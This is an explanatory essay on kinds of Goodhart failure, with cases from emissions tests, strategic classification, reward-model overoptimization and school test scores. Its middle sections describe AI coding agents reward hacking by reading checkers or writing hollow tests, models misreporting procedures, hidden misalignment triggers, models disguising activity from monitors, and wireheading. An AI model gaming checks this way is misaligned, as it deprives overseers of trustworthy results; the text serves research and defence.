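Experts disagree about why the old cars failed. The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, examined diesels built before the on-road test and found suspicious NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. It took these levels as a sign that the cars probably contained a prohibited defeat device, which weakens the emission controls outside the test. Other engineers have argued that deliberate cheating explains only a few cases, and that most manufacturers tuned their engines for laboratory conditions and neglected other conditions. The ICCT's account describes an adversarial failure, while the second looks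 more like an extremal one, because test results stopped tracking road emissions outside the range that the test covered.

The regulators did not have to decide between the two. A car can meet the limit in traffic, on hills and in varying weather only if its emission controls work there, whatever its maker intended. The new rules are public, so the test doesn't depend on a secret. It is hard to game because road conditions vary more than a laboratory schedule does. It still covers a limited range of conditions. Three cars approved under the new test emitted more NOx in freezing weather and at high altitude than in milder conditions, although they still met the on-road NOx requirement.

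### Telling gaming from improvement

A factory can respond to a measure by installing a filter or by switching one on only for the auditor's visit, but the regulator wants only the first response. Computer scientists study such responses as strategic classification, in which people change their own features to get a better decision from a rule. Early work treated all such changes as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that telling gaming from improvement is a causal problem.

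Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This makes applicants better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if good engineers merely tend to contribute, and the company's records could look the same in both cases.

They define the improvement a rule causes as the average true quality after people respond to it, minus the average before. The rule encourages improvement if the result is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

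It would be convenient if a company could avoid gaming just by rewarding only the features that cause quality. Miller and colleagues show that this is neither a complete test nor always necessary. Suppose studying raises skill and skill raises a test score, but the company sees only the score. An applicant can study more, by an amount s, and can raise the score by an amount t, partly through tricks that have nothing to do with skill. She gains t, and her effort costs

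½ × (s² + 2k × s × t + (1 + k²) × t²)

where k describes how the two activities interact. If k is negative, doing one makes the other cheaper, as when studying the subject also makes the tricks easier to learn. If k is positive, they compete for her time. Setting the derivatives of gain minus cost to zero gives t = 1 and s = −k.

| | Change in score | Change in studying | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
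| Studying and tricks help each other (k = −0.5) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| No interaction (k = 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| They compete (k = 0.5) | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores rise by the same amount and the causal diagram is the same in all three cases, yet the rule helps applicants in the first case and harms them in the third. The company therefore needs to know how much effort or money the responses take, as well as what causes what.

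Their main theorem shows that designing good incentives unavoidably involves causal reasoning. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which is the cause in each pair. Suppose we also have a procedure that, for any target, either finds a rule that encourages people to improve it or determines that no such rule exists. To find the direction of the link between A and B, we make B the target and let people freely change A but nothing else. If A causes B, a rule that rewards the right change to A will improve B, and the procedure finds one. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, so the procedure finds that no rule exists. Repeating this for every link gives us the whole causal diagram. Anyone who can always design good incentives can therefore also solve causal discovery, which data from passive observation can't solve in general.

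The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises B on average, which is not always true. If B is A multiplied by a random number that averages zero, A affects B, but no setting of A raises B's average. Miller and colleagues also stress that they have not proved that good incentives are impossible to design. A company can run an experiment to find out the direction of causation.

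*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the usual assumption that people's true outcomes stay fixed when they change their features. Its method therefore has to account for changes in both features and outcomes.

So the adversarial remedy includes the causal one whenever the decision-maker wants people to improve and can reward only their features, but it need not when she can measure the goal. The colleges in Gujarat re-measured the emissions themselves, so they did not need to know which features of a factory cause pollution. The only causal knowledge they needed was that factories, which knew in advance when the auditors would come, could run their cleaning equipment for the day. An unannounced visit prevents this.

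Treating every response to a measure as an attack discourages useful responses. A company that ignores open-source contributions because some applicants fake them also stops rewarding the people who would have learned from making them. Miller and colleagues note that rules designed only to prevent gaming can be too strict for this reason and can harm the people they judge.

### Hardening tests for AI agents

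Developers of AI coding agents often use automatic tests to decide whether an agent's work earns reward, and some agents pass the tests without doing the task. A security engineer would first look at what the agent can access and try to isolate the agent from whatever scores its work.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of hardening across its tasks and models. The full set of measures cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%, and the agents completed almost exactly as many tasks as before (82.8% against 83.2%). Protecting the boundary around the evaluation reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and limiting access to files reduced them by 36.9%, so here too the combined measures did much more than the best single one.

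Those tests contained known kinds of weakness. A developer with ordinary tests has to find the weaknesses first, and there may be many. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in the command line. The researchers told three leading models to look for hacks, without showing them the checker's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89. Agents would hack less often without this encouragement, but more tasks probably have a weakness than these models found, since a better model might find more.

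Repairing one weakness can leave others, so the developers have to search again after every repair. Until recently they did this by hand for each kind of task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes to automate it by having one process attack the checker while another repairs it. The audit also raises the question of whether a weaker model with enough computing time can harden a test against a stronger one. If it can't, the developer needs a model at least as capable as the one she is worried about.

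A low rate of hacking is also less reassuring in training than in a test. At 0.8%, a million training runs would contain 8,000 exploits, and if the checker rewards them all, training makes them more common. The benchmark's hacking rate rose sharply when tasks had five linked steps instead of one or two, and developers want agents for long tasks.

It is hard to say whether such an agent is an adversary, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition depends on the agent's goals, which researchers can't observe. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a method of planting weaknesses in a test so that researchers can see when an agent uses one. Even then, they can't always tell whether the agent meant to cheat, because it may open a file without planning to exploit it, and a weak model may trigger the planted bug by accident. The agent's intent doesn't matter for hardening, because a locked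 file stops accidents as well as attacks.

A reinforcement learning system's tendency to hack comes from the reward, as the cobra breeders' did. Garrabrant's example of adversarial failure is instead an AI system that behaves well during training, while it lacks the power to take over, and then pursues its own aims. Removing a loophole from training may not change those aims once the system has them.

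### Changing what the hack teaches

The first case could turn into the second. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) warn that a model which learns to hack and is not caught may go on to misbehave more broadly. They cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study of this danger by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

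The Anthropic researchers used inoculation prompting, a remedy that leaves the hack possible. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the hack, and removes it afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the bad behaviour to a context that doesn't occur in ordinary use. A model that earns reward by cheating when told not to may learn to cheat in general, but if the instruction asks for the cheat, the model may learn only to follow instructions.

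In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), other researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on coding solutions that all passed the tests by cheating. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model performed better after training than before, presumably because the cheating solutions also taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Four prompts unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the content of the instruction mattered. When half of the examples were correct solutions, the model improved with every inoculation prompt.

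*Countdown-Code* (2026) has a starker result. Two models of similar size solved arithmetic puzzles whose checker had a loophole, and their training prompt described the loophole. They exploited it nearly every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the description.

Hardening repairs the proxy, so that a high reward again means a correct solution. Inoculation leaves the training reward nearly useless as a measure of whether the model solved the puzzle, and tries to limit what the model learns from it. A developer who wants the model to learn to solve the puzzles still has to repair the checker. Inoculation helps with the loopholes she hasn't found, if a general instruction covers them.

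That may be why results elsewhere are more mixed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the apparent benefit may come from removing a familiar prompt. If a model has always seen one fixed prompt in training, any behaviour it learned there may weaken without that prompt, whether or not the prompt mentioned hacking. The experiment with four unrelated prompts suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

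The bad behaviour also remains in the model and can reappear in the right context, a problem that a security engineer would recognise. The review describes evidence that sentences similar in form to the inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour, even if they mean the opposite. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts would then conclude that the remedy had worked.

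Changing the model's beliefs instead of its prompt does not seem to be enough. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), further training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the broader misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

Meek and colleagues tried to suppress hacking while the model works, without retraining it or removing the weakness it exploits. They used coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. In one method, they added a list of principles against reward hacking to the agent's instructions. In the other, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with hacking, and reduced the activity along it whenever it exceeded a threshold. They found that both methods reduced hacking, and that the second did so without much loss of ability. They expect written rules to work less well over long tasks,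 as the instructions get lost among everything else the agent is processing.

The internal signal is useful only if developers keep it separate from training, just as Gujarat had to separate the auditor from the factory. If developers reward a model for a low reading, the reading becomes another proxy, and Meek and colleagues warn that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity.

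### Which defence to choose

A decision-maker who knows that a failure is regressional at least knows to shrink her forecast. If she knows that it is adversarial, she has a kind of expert to call, or a list of questions to ask, such as who gains from a false reading, what they can reach, and when they know that somebody is checking. The useful answer in Gujarat was that the factory paid the auditor, and in Europe that the test didn't resemble driving. A regulator who knew only that both failures involved gaming could not have told which called for a central fund and which for portable exhaust meters.

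The remedies also overlap heavily with the generic ones. The on-road test and the hardened test are better proxies, and re-measurement is a check on the goal. Most of what security engineers add is about keeping people and AI systems from gaming such a check as they did the first measure, by considering who pays for it, who has access to it and who knows when it will happen.

The label does change how a decision-maker plans for the time after a repair, though it doesn't show what to repair first. Random error in a height measurement won't grow because a club corrects for it, and a wind gauge won't develop a new fault in response to a repair. A factory, a contractor or an AI system in training may well find another way to game the measure. A team with good reason to call a failure adversarial should therefore reserve money for a second and third search, and keep at least one check that nobody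 optimises against.

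## Can a failure be classified before a remedy is chosen?

A Goodhart category can guide the choice of remedy only if someone can identify it beforehand. For example, a team that sets money aside for a second and third search has to suspect an adversary before it finds one. Garrabrant, Manheim and Demski have described signs that distinguish the four categories, and researchers at OpenAI tried to measure how much of each occurred in one experiment.

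### Signs that appear late

Regressional failure leaves the relation between proxy and goal intact. If proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution, options with higher proxy scores keep getting better on average however far the search goes, and extremal failure never occurs. A team could therefore measure the goal for options across a range of proxy scores and look for a point where its average stops rising.

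It may well miss that point. In the truncated bell curve, only about one point in 130 lies beyond the score at which the average goal peaks. A team that checks 100 random points has a 46% chance of seeing none of them, and its data will look like an ordinary bell curve. It could check the highest-scoring options instead, but it would first have to search harder to find them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare the two kinds to interpolation (estimating between measured cases) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). They warn that a decision-maker who optimises weakly may not see extremal failure.

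Causal failure occurs when a decision-maker intervenes to change a measure, but not when they only use it to select cases. Detecting the failure therefore requires an intervention, which can do harm. A doctor who selected heart attack survivors with few extra heartbeats would have picked the safer patients, but it took the deaths in the CAST trial to show that suppressing the extra heartbeats did not make patients safer.

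Adversaries are even harder to detect in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary has a reason to wait until the tests are over to manipulate anything. An adversary that a powerful search happens to produce inside a system won't exist until the search is powerful enough. Finding no manipulation in tests is therefore weak evidence that there is no adversary.

Sometimes there is an early sign of the type of failure. The Gujarat auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, which suggests that someone was aiming for it, but the same cluster could have appeared honestly if factories had cleaned their exhaust just enough to comply. Only the colleges' re-measurements, which checked the goal itself, ruled that out.

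A correct diagnosis can also stop being correct as optimisation increases. If the kinds of failure appear in the order that Demski and Garrabrant suggest, with regressional failure first, a team that studies its proxy under weak optimisation will correctly find regressional failure. It will then shrink its forecasts, optimise harder and run into a different kind of failure. The team needs a way to predict the effects of strong optimisation from what it sees under weak optimisation.

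### Two curves for a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for such a method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the goal. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

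"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. The paper measures optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original model's outputs. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.18 for ten answers and 2.43 for a thousand.

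The gold reward R, counted from the original model's average, rose and then fell. Two short formulas describe the curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Logarithms here are natural. α controls how fast the gold reward rises, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. A team that has estimated both from a small amount of optimisation can calculate where the gold reward will peak, which is at d = α/2β for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

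Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This is far better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. However, the extrapolation is smaller than it seems, because a sixtyfold increase in n raises d only from 2.43 to 3.16. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curves from small distances to large ones, but they had picked that formula by experimenting with the full set of results.

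### Reading the curves by kind

They start from the noise model behind shrinkage, in which the expected gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so under pure regressional failure the gold reward would follow a straight line with a lower slope. They therefore interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional failure. If, hypothetically, the proxy score rose by 1.5 for each unit of d and α were 1, a third of the apparent gain would be noise.

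The noise model predicts that the gold reward follows a straight line, but the reward rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that either the noise had a different shape, such as heavy-tailed error, or another kind of failure was present. They attributed β mostly to extremal failure, since optimisation moves the answers away from the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which they took as a sign that larger proxies are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

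If α is regressional, it should rise as the proxy becomes less noisy, because in the normal model the gold reward's slope is 1.41 times the correlation between proxy and goal (with the gold reward's standard deviation set to 1). But under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes. Perhaps larger proxies were no less noisy near the starting point and only failed less badly far from it. Or perhaps α in reinforcement learning mostly reflects how the training method uses the distance it moves from the starting point. The curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

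### What the reading predicts about remedies

Developers often collect fresh human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate what this achieves. Suppose the developer covers a total distance d in k rounds, each of length d/k, and trains a new reward model before every round. One round earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of them gives:

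R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The table gives this amount for α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, the distance at which the gold reward peaks without retraining.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Part from α | Part from β | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 4.48 | −2.69 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 4.48 | −1.45 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 4.48 | −0.20 | 4.28 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 4.48 | +1.04 | 5.52 |

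Four rounds more than double the gold reward and remove nearly all of the extremal loss, but leave the α part unchanged. This is the clearest prediction yet derived from the four Goodhart categories about which part of a failure a remedy will fix.

This depends on two assumptions that Gao, Schulman and Hilton made: α and β stay the same from round to round, and the distances add up. Because they held α fixed, they partly assumed that retraining leaves regressional failure unchanged. If fresh data also made the reward model less noisy, α would change too. In the last row of the table, with eight rounds, the loss turns into a gain, which makes no sense as a measure of extremal failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton said that the formula must fail below some minimum distance per round.

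Retraining is also a generic remedy, since it provides a better proxy. The matched remedy for extremal failure is conservatism, which they tested with the KL penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping, letting the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but no higher gold reward. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. In their experiment, though, a team that had correctly interpreted its β as extremal and chosen the most common matched remedy would have gained nothing over stopping sooner.

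### Later tests

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the retraining whose effects Gao, Schulman and Hilton had only calculated. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 or 160 million, and ran four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Most of their results come from eight repeated runs.

Retraining helped a great deal. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such divergences when the developer restarted from the original language model each time. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds. Every version still showed some overoptimisation, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds.

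These findings fit the formula only loosely. A gain proportional to log k also fades, since going from one round to two adds 0.69 to log k and going from three to four adds 0.29. But the most successful method goes back to the start each round, so it never accumulates distance. Its benefit must come from a better reward model, and the formula holds that model's quality constant. The method closest to the formula's set-up, in which each round continues from the last model, did worst, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This was not quite a fair test of the formula, which assumes short stages, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. They found that a model which has already gone too far is hard to rescue. They did not fit the log k term or divide the remaining loss by kind.

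Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the gold-reward design with much newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026). The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for each M.

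The peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than its square root. Under either form, the peak rises slowly as data is added. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise the square root of log M by only 40%.

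Their theory is interesting here because it contains no extremal region. An optimiser has to choose among answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and its only information is the M comparisons. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, then:

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

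If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the second limit takes over at K = 8.7, about the divergence of a best-of-16,000 search. Optimising past that point can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information. So a developer can use the amount of data to estimate roughly when to stop, without deciding which kind of failure to expect.

The extremal reading could still be right, because the theory limits how high the gold reward can go but doesn't explain why it later falls. With the ideal proxy in the proof, the average gold and proxy rewards agree, and the gold reward would level off. Aouad and colleagues did not try to split the loss by kind, so the division into α and β still rests mainly on the original paper's argument.

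Fitted curves of this sort also need careful interpretation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of reward models that generate text, fits six coefficients to sixteen configurations and warns that a close fit within the sample doesn't establish a universal law. It also sets aside its earlier curves of reward against KL divergence because the researchers could no longer reconstruct how they had processed the distances.

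### What the curves can't separate

The experiment could distinguish at most two of the four kinds of failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data, and they treated noise as a special case of causal failure. Adversarial failure could not occur because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the curves might stop holding once models are able to do so.

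A curve in which gold reward lags behind the proxy reveals little about the cause, because either extremal or causal failure could produce it. Answer length has been used as an example of both. In the extremal case, longer answers are better in the training data, but the proxy keeps rewarding length after the benefit runs out. In the causal case, informative answers tend to be long, but length itself adds nothing. A limit on length would suit the extremal case, and tie training would suit the causal one. Telling them apart would require lengthening answers without adding information and measuring the effect on gold reward.

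Gao, Schulman and Hilton's use of "causal" also conflicts with Garrabrant's sign of causal failure. Best-of-n sampling only picks among answers the model has already written, so by Garrabrant's account it should be free of causal failure. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, the longest of a hundred sampled answers will tend to be informative. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe causal failure as arising from selection for a feature.

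"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which offers a rough test for causal failures as Garrabrant defines them. A failure that appeared only under reinforcement learning would be a good candidate. The gold reward followed the proxy score in a similar way under both methods, and it eventually peaked higher under reinforcement learning. This suggests that little of the failure was causal, although one can argue about whether training a model counts as intervening on its answers.

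The distance d also has a different meaning for each method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same change in reward, so α and β depend on the optimiser as well as the proxy. A developer who switches methods has to measure α and β again.

The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single failure can look different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers, by proxy score, was a sponge. The best of a hundred was a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had the highest gold reward, 0.55. Someone who saw only the tornado could not tell from that answer whether it was an unlucky draw or a sign of overoptimisation.

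Finally, the gold reward is also a proxy. Raters may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, as when a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment leaves out this kind of failure.

### Disagreement over labels

Classifying a failure is harder still for people who have only a description of it. One forum writer listed the ways in which other people's agreement can mislead someone who pursues it. One was power, since people give way in arguments to those who have power over them. He labelled this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal. Depending on which label he kept, he would have turned to security engineering, causal modelling or shrinkage.

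He also found that some regressional and extremal cases seemed to be the same mistake at different scales, such as having power over a friend in one list and being the dictator of a small country in the other. He drew the line at the normal range of human experience but admitted that he had no mathematical reason for putting it there. A reader replied that the two kinds are mutually exclusive, because a regressional signal fails as soon as one optimises it, while an extremal signal works for a while first. This is wrong for the simple noise model, where the goal keeps improving. Garrabrant himself told another reader that one can't separate the two completely.

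The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes the more basic objection that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. Very tall people are still better at basketball on average, so height is still a good measure. The writer would reserve the term for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure brings. If we accept this, the taxonomy loses the category whose matched remedy has the most exact formula.

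The same writer notes that the taxonomy defines regressional and extremal failure by statistics and adversarial failure by agents. With such different definitions, it is hard to show that the categories are exclusive or cover every case. One of the post's examples seems to fit none of them well. A colleague was training an AI agent to cross a room, and the episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds. Penalties were common and rewards hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once. The example involves no noise or opponent, and leaving a room is not an extreme action. One could call the failure causal, because ending the episode improves the score without getting the agent across the room, but the obvious repair, a penalty for leaving, doesn't depend on that classification.

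Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had admitted in their paper that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He later concluded, in work on systems with several agents, that all their failures take forms that a single agent's failures can take. If so, a case can be both adversarial and extremal, and an analyst who stops after finding one correct label has only part of the diagnosis.

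The post suggested testing the taxonomy by collecting known examples and sorting them into the four kinds. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar published such a mapping in August 2019 for specification problems, in which a designer's stated objective differs from the intended one. A mapping by one team can show whether the cases fit the categories, but not whether a second team would sort them the same way.

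Wireheading fits several of the Goodhart categories. An AI system wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. *Some Comments* tentatively treats this as a form of adversarial failure. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency*, consider calling it extremal, because typical actions leave the reward signal alone and only the highest-scoring ones seize it. They also consider causal, because the system's intervention breaks the link between the signal and good behaviour. They leave open whether it is a fifth kind.

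Wireheading has a remedy, at least on paper, and nobody had to settle which Goodhart category wireheading belongs to in order to find it. If a box inside the system issues the reward, a system that wants a high output from the box has a reason to tamper with it. Designers can instead have the system predict the outcome of each plan and use the box, as it is now, to score that outcome. A plan to tamper with the box then scores badly, because the untampered box gives its outcome a low score. Demski and Garrabrant report that many other defences against wireheading fail and that this change removes the problem. Designers still have to specify what the box should value, and a system that learns its values from people may try to change the people.

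### Labels in recent papers

Newer work applies the four categories more confidently but less consistently. Belenky, Itria and Johns write in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that each kind implies a different mitigation, but where they describe the kinds, they give a definition and an example of each rather than a mitigation. The examples also overlap. In their examples, the failure is extremal when a coding agent responds to "maximize test coverage" with tests that check nothing, and causal when it responds to "add unit tests" with tests that pass without any real development effort behind them. A developer would probably want the same repair for both, a check that the tests can fail when the code is wrong.

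Their adversarial example is a chatbot that has learned to agree with ambiguous requests, and they suggest that the training signal acts as the adversary. A training signal has no aims, so this departs from Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. They also classify whole categories of exploit. They count hollow implementations, in which the agent satisfies the checker without doing the task, as extremal, and reading the checker's source code for the expected answers as adversarial. But the same agent under the same reward might do either, depending on which files it can open.

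*The Compliance Gap* (2026) contains a theorem about AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. For example, a system may write that it will read each file individually and then open them all with one command. Nine raters could not reliably detect this from the text alone. The paper classifies it as regressional failure, by which it means a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In the original taxonomy, however, the correlation survives regressional failure, which is why shrinkage works. Shrinking the ratings would not show which systems had read the files individually, but a record of the commands they ran would.

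### Do labellers agree?

A search in October 2026 found no study that measured how often people assign the same case to the same one of the four Goodhart categories. Researchers have measured agreement on simpler judgements about reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five of the researchers independently labelled 120 samples on an ordered scale, without seeing the reward or the training step. Pairs agreed on the label 85.1% of the time, and all five agreed on 85 of the samples. This agreement is high, but the five had designed the study together, and the Goodhart categories, unlike their scale, have no order.

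According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AI judges agreed more about which cases were relatively suspicious than about which category a case belonged to. If people behave the same way, they will agree fairly well that a measure has gone wrong, and how badly, but less well on which kind of failure it is.

Belenky, Itria and Johns propose the kind of dataset that could settle whether a failure can be classified before a remedy is chosen. They would label every hacking run in their collection with its Goodhart kind and with the defect in the checker that made the hack possible. If several people labeled the runs independently before anyone tried a repair, the results would show how closely their labels agree. The researchers could then repair the checkers and see which label better predicted the repair that worked. The defect label has an advantage, because someone who knows that the agent could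 read the expected answers already knows which file to lock.

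## What happens to the matched remedies when several failures occur at once?

People who label the same case differently may all be right, because a case can contain more than one kind of failure. In the 1990s, for example, many American states began to reward or punish schools for their pupils' average test scores, a proxy for what the pupils had learned. Researchers have since found that luck, coaching and altered marks affected such scores, and each problem has its own remedy. Any state that ranks its schools by test scores could face all three problems, but the researchers worked in different states, so their studies don't show what happens when one state applies all the remedies together.

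### Luck in small schools

Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, report that the median American elementary school has 69 pupils in each grade. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1, chance differences in which children are in the grade give that school's average a standard error of 0.12. The standard error is 0.20 for a school with 25 pupils in the grade and 0.08 for one with 150. Small schools therefore appear more often at both ends of a ranking, and a state that rewards the highest-ranked schools and punishes the lowest-ranked gives its large schools little incentive.

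Luck matters even more if every racial and ethnic group in a school has to reach a target. Suppose each group has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A school with four groups then succeeds only 66% of the time, even if it teaches just as well as a school with one group.

In *Improving School Accountability Measures* (2001), Kane and Staiger estimated how much of the variation between schools is luck. For an average-sized elementary school in North Carolina, they attributed 28% of the variance in fifth-grade reading scores to the sample of pupils and about 10% to other temporary causes. For pupils' gains between fourth and fifth grade, less than half of the variance came from lasting differences between schools. So gains better reflect what a school has taught, but they are also noisier. Their remedy, a form of shrinkage, uses a school's other results to estimate the lasting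 part.

Shrinkage makes the forecasts more accurate, but it can distort how many schools win a prize. Suppose schools' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the state gives a prize to every school more than 0.4 above the mean. The table gives the share of schools that would win.

| | 25 pupils in the grade | 150 pupils in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that deserve the prize | 2.3% | 2.3% |
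| Winners by raw score | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Winners by shrunken score | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Small schools win prizes too often when a state uses raw scores, but shrinkage pulls their scores so far towards the mean that an excellent small school almost never wins. A state that has correctly diagnosed regressional failure and applied the matched remedy therefore still has to decide how to give out prizes fairly.

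### Coaching and altered marks

Kentucky gave schools cash rewards for raising their scores on a state test called KIRIS. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compares these gains with the state's results on NAEP, a national test that only a sample of pupils take and that has no consequences for their schools. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

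| Subject and period | KIRIS | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Fourth-grade mathematics, 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Some of the difference could arise because two tests never cover exactly the same material. But it would be surprising if pupils' reading really improved by three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years without any gain on another reading test. Teachers had probably concentrated on the content and format of KIRIS questions.

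NAEP served here as an audit test, a second measure that nobody was trying to raise. It showed that much of the gain was inflated, but it didn't stop the coaching. Because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, it also couldn't show which schools' scores were inflated.

The third problem was in New York, where pupils must pass the Regents exams to graduate from high school. Teachers used to mark the exams at the pupils' own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found fewer scores just below the pass marks, and more just above, than they would expect from a smooth curve. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks.

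In 2011, New York State stopped schools from re-marking papers that had fallen just short, and New York City later moved the marking away from pupils' own schools. These reforms eliminated the manipulation. Dee and colleagues found no sign that pressure on schools to raise their results had caused it. Teachers seem to have wanted to help their pupils, so ending rewards for schools would probably not have worked.

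The change in marking had a drawback. Dee and colleagues estimated that an inflated score had raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. The gain in graduation makes it hard to say that the manipulation harmed the goal, unless the state decides how much it values graduation compared with what pupils know.

| Remedy | What it fixed | What remained |
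|---|---|---|
| Shrinking school averages | Forecasts for small schools | Coaching, altered marks and unfair prizes |
| A second test without rewards | The estimate of how much pupils had gained | The coaching itself, and doubt about which schools did it |
| New marking rules | Altered marks near the pass marks | Coaching and luck |

### Inflation that looks like quality

If a state uses several remedies, the order matters. Suppose real quality, yearly luck, and inflation from coaching each have a variance of 1 across schools. The three are independent, and each school's inflation stays the same every year.

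A state that compares scores over several years can separate luck, which changes from year to year, from whatever lasts. It would find that two-thirds of the variance in scores lasts, so it would estimate each school's real quality by keeping two-thirds of the school's distance from the average. But half of the lasting variance is inflation, so it should keep only one-third. For schools that score 3 above average, it would forecast a real quality of 2 above average, but their real quality would average only 1 above.

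More data from the same test makes this error worse. If the state averages four years of scores, the variance due to luck falls to 0.25 and the state keeps 89% of each score, when it should keep 44%. It then forecasts 2.67 for schools that score 3, although their real quality averages 1.33. Measuring again is a good remedy for luck, but here it also leads the state to trust the inflated part of the score more.

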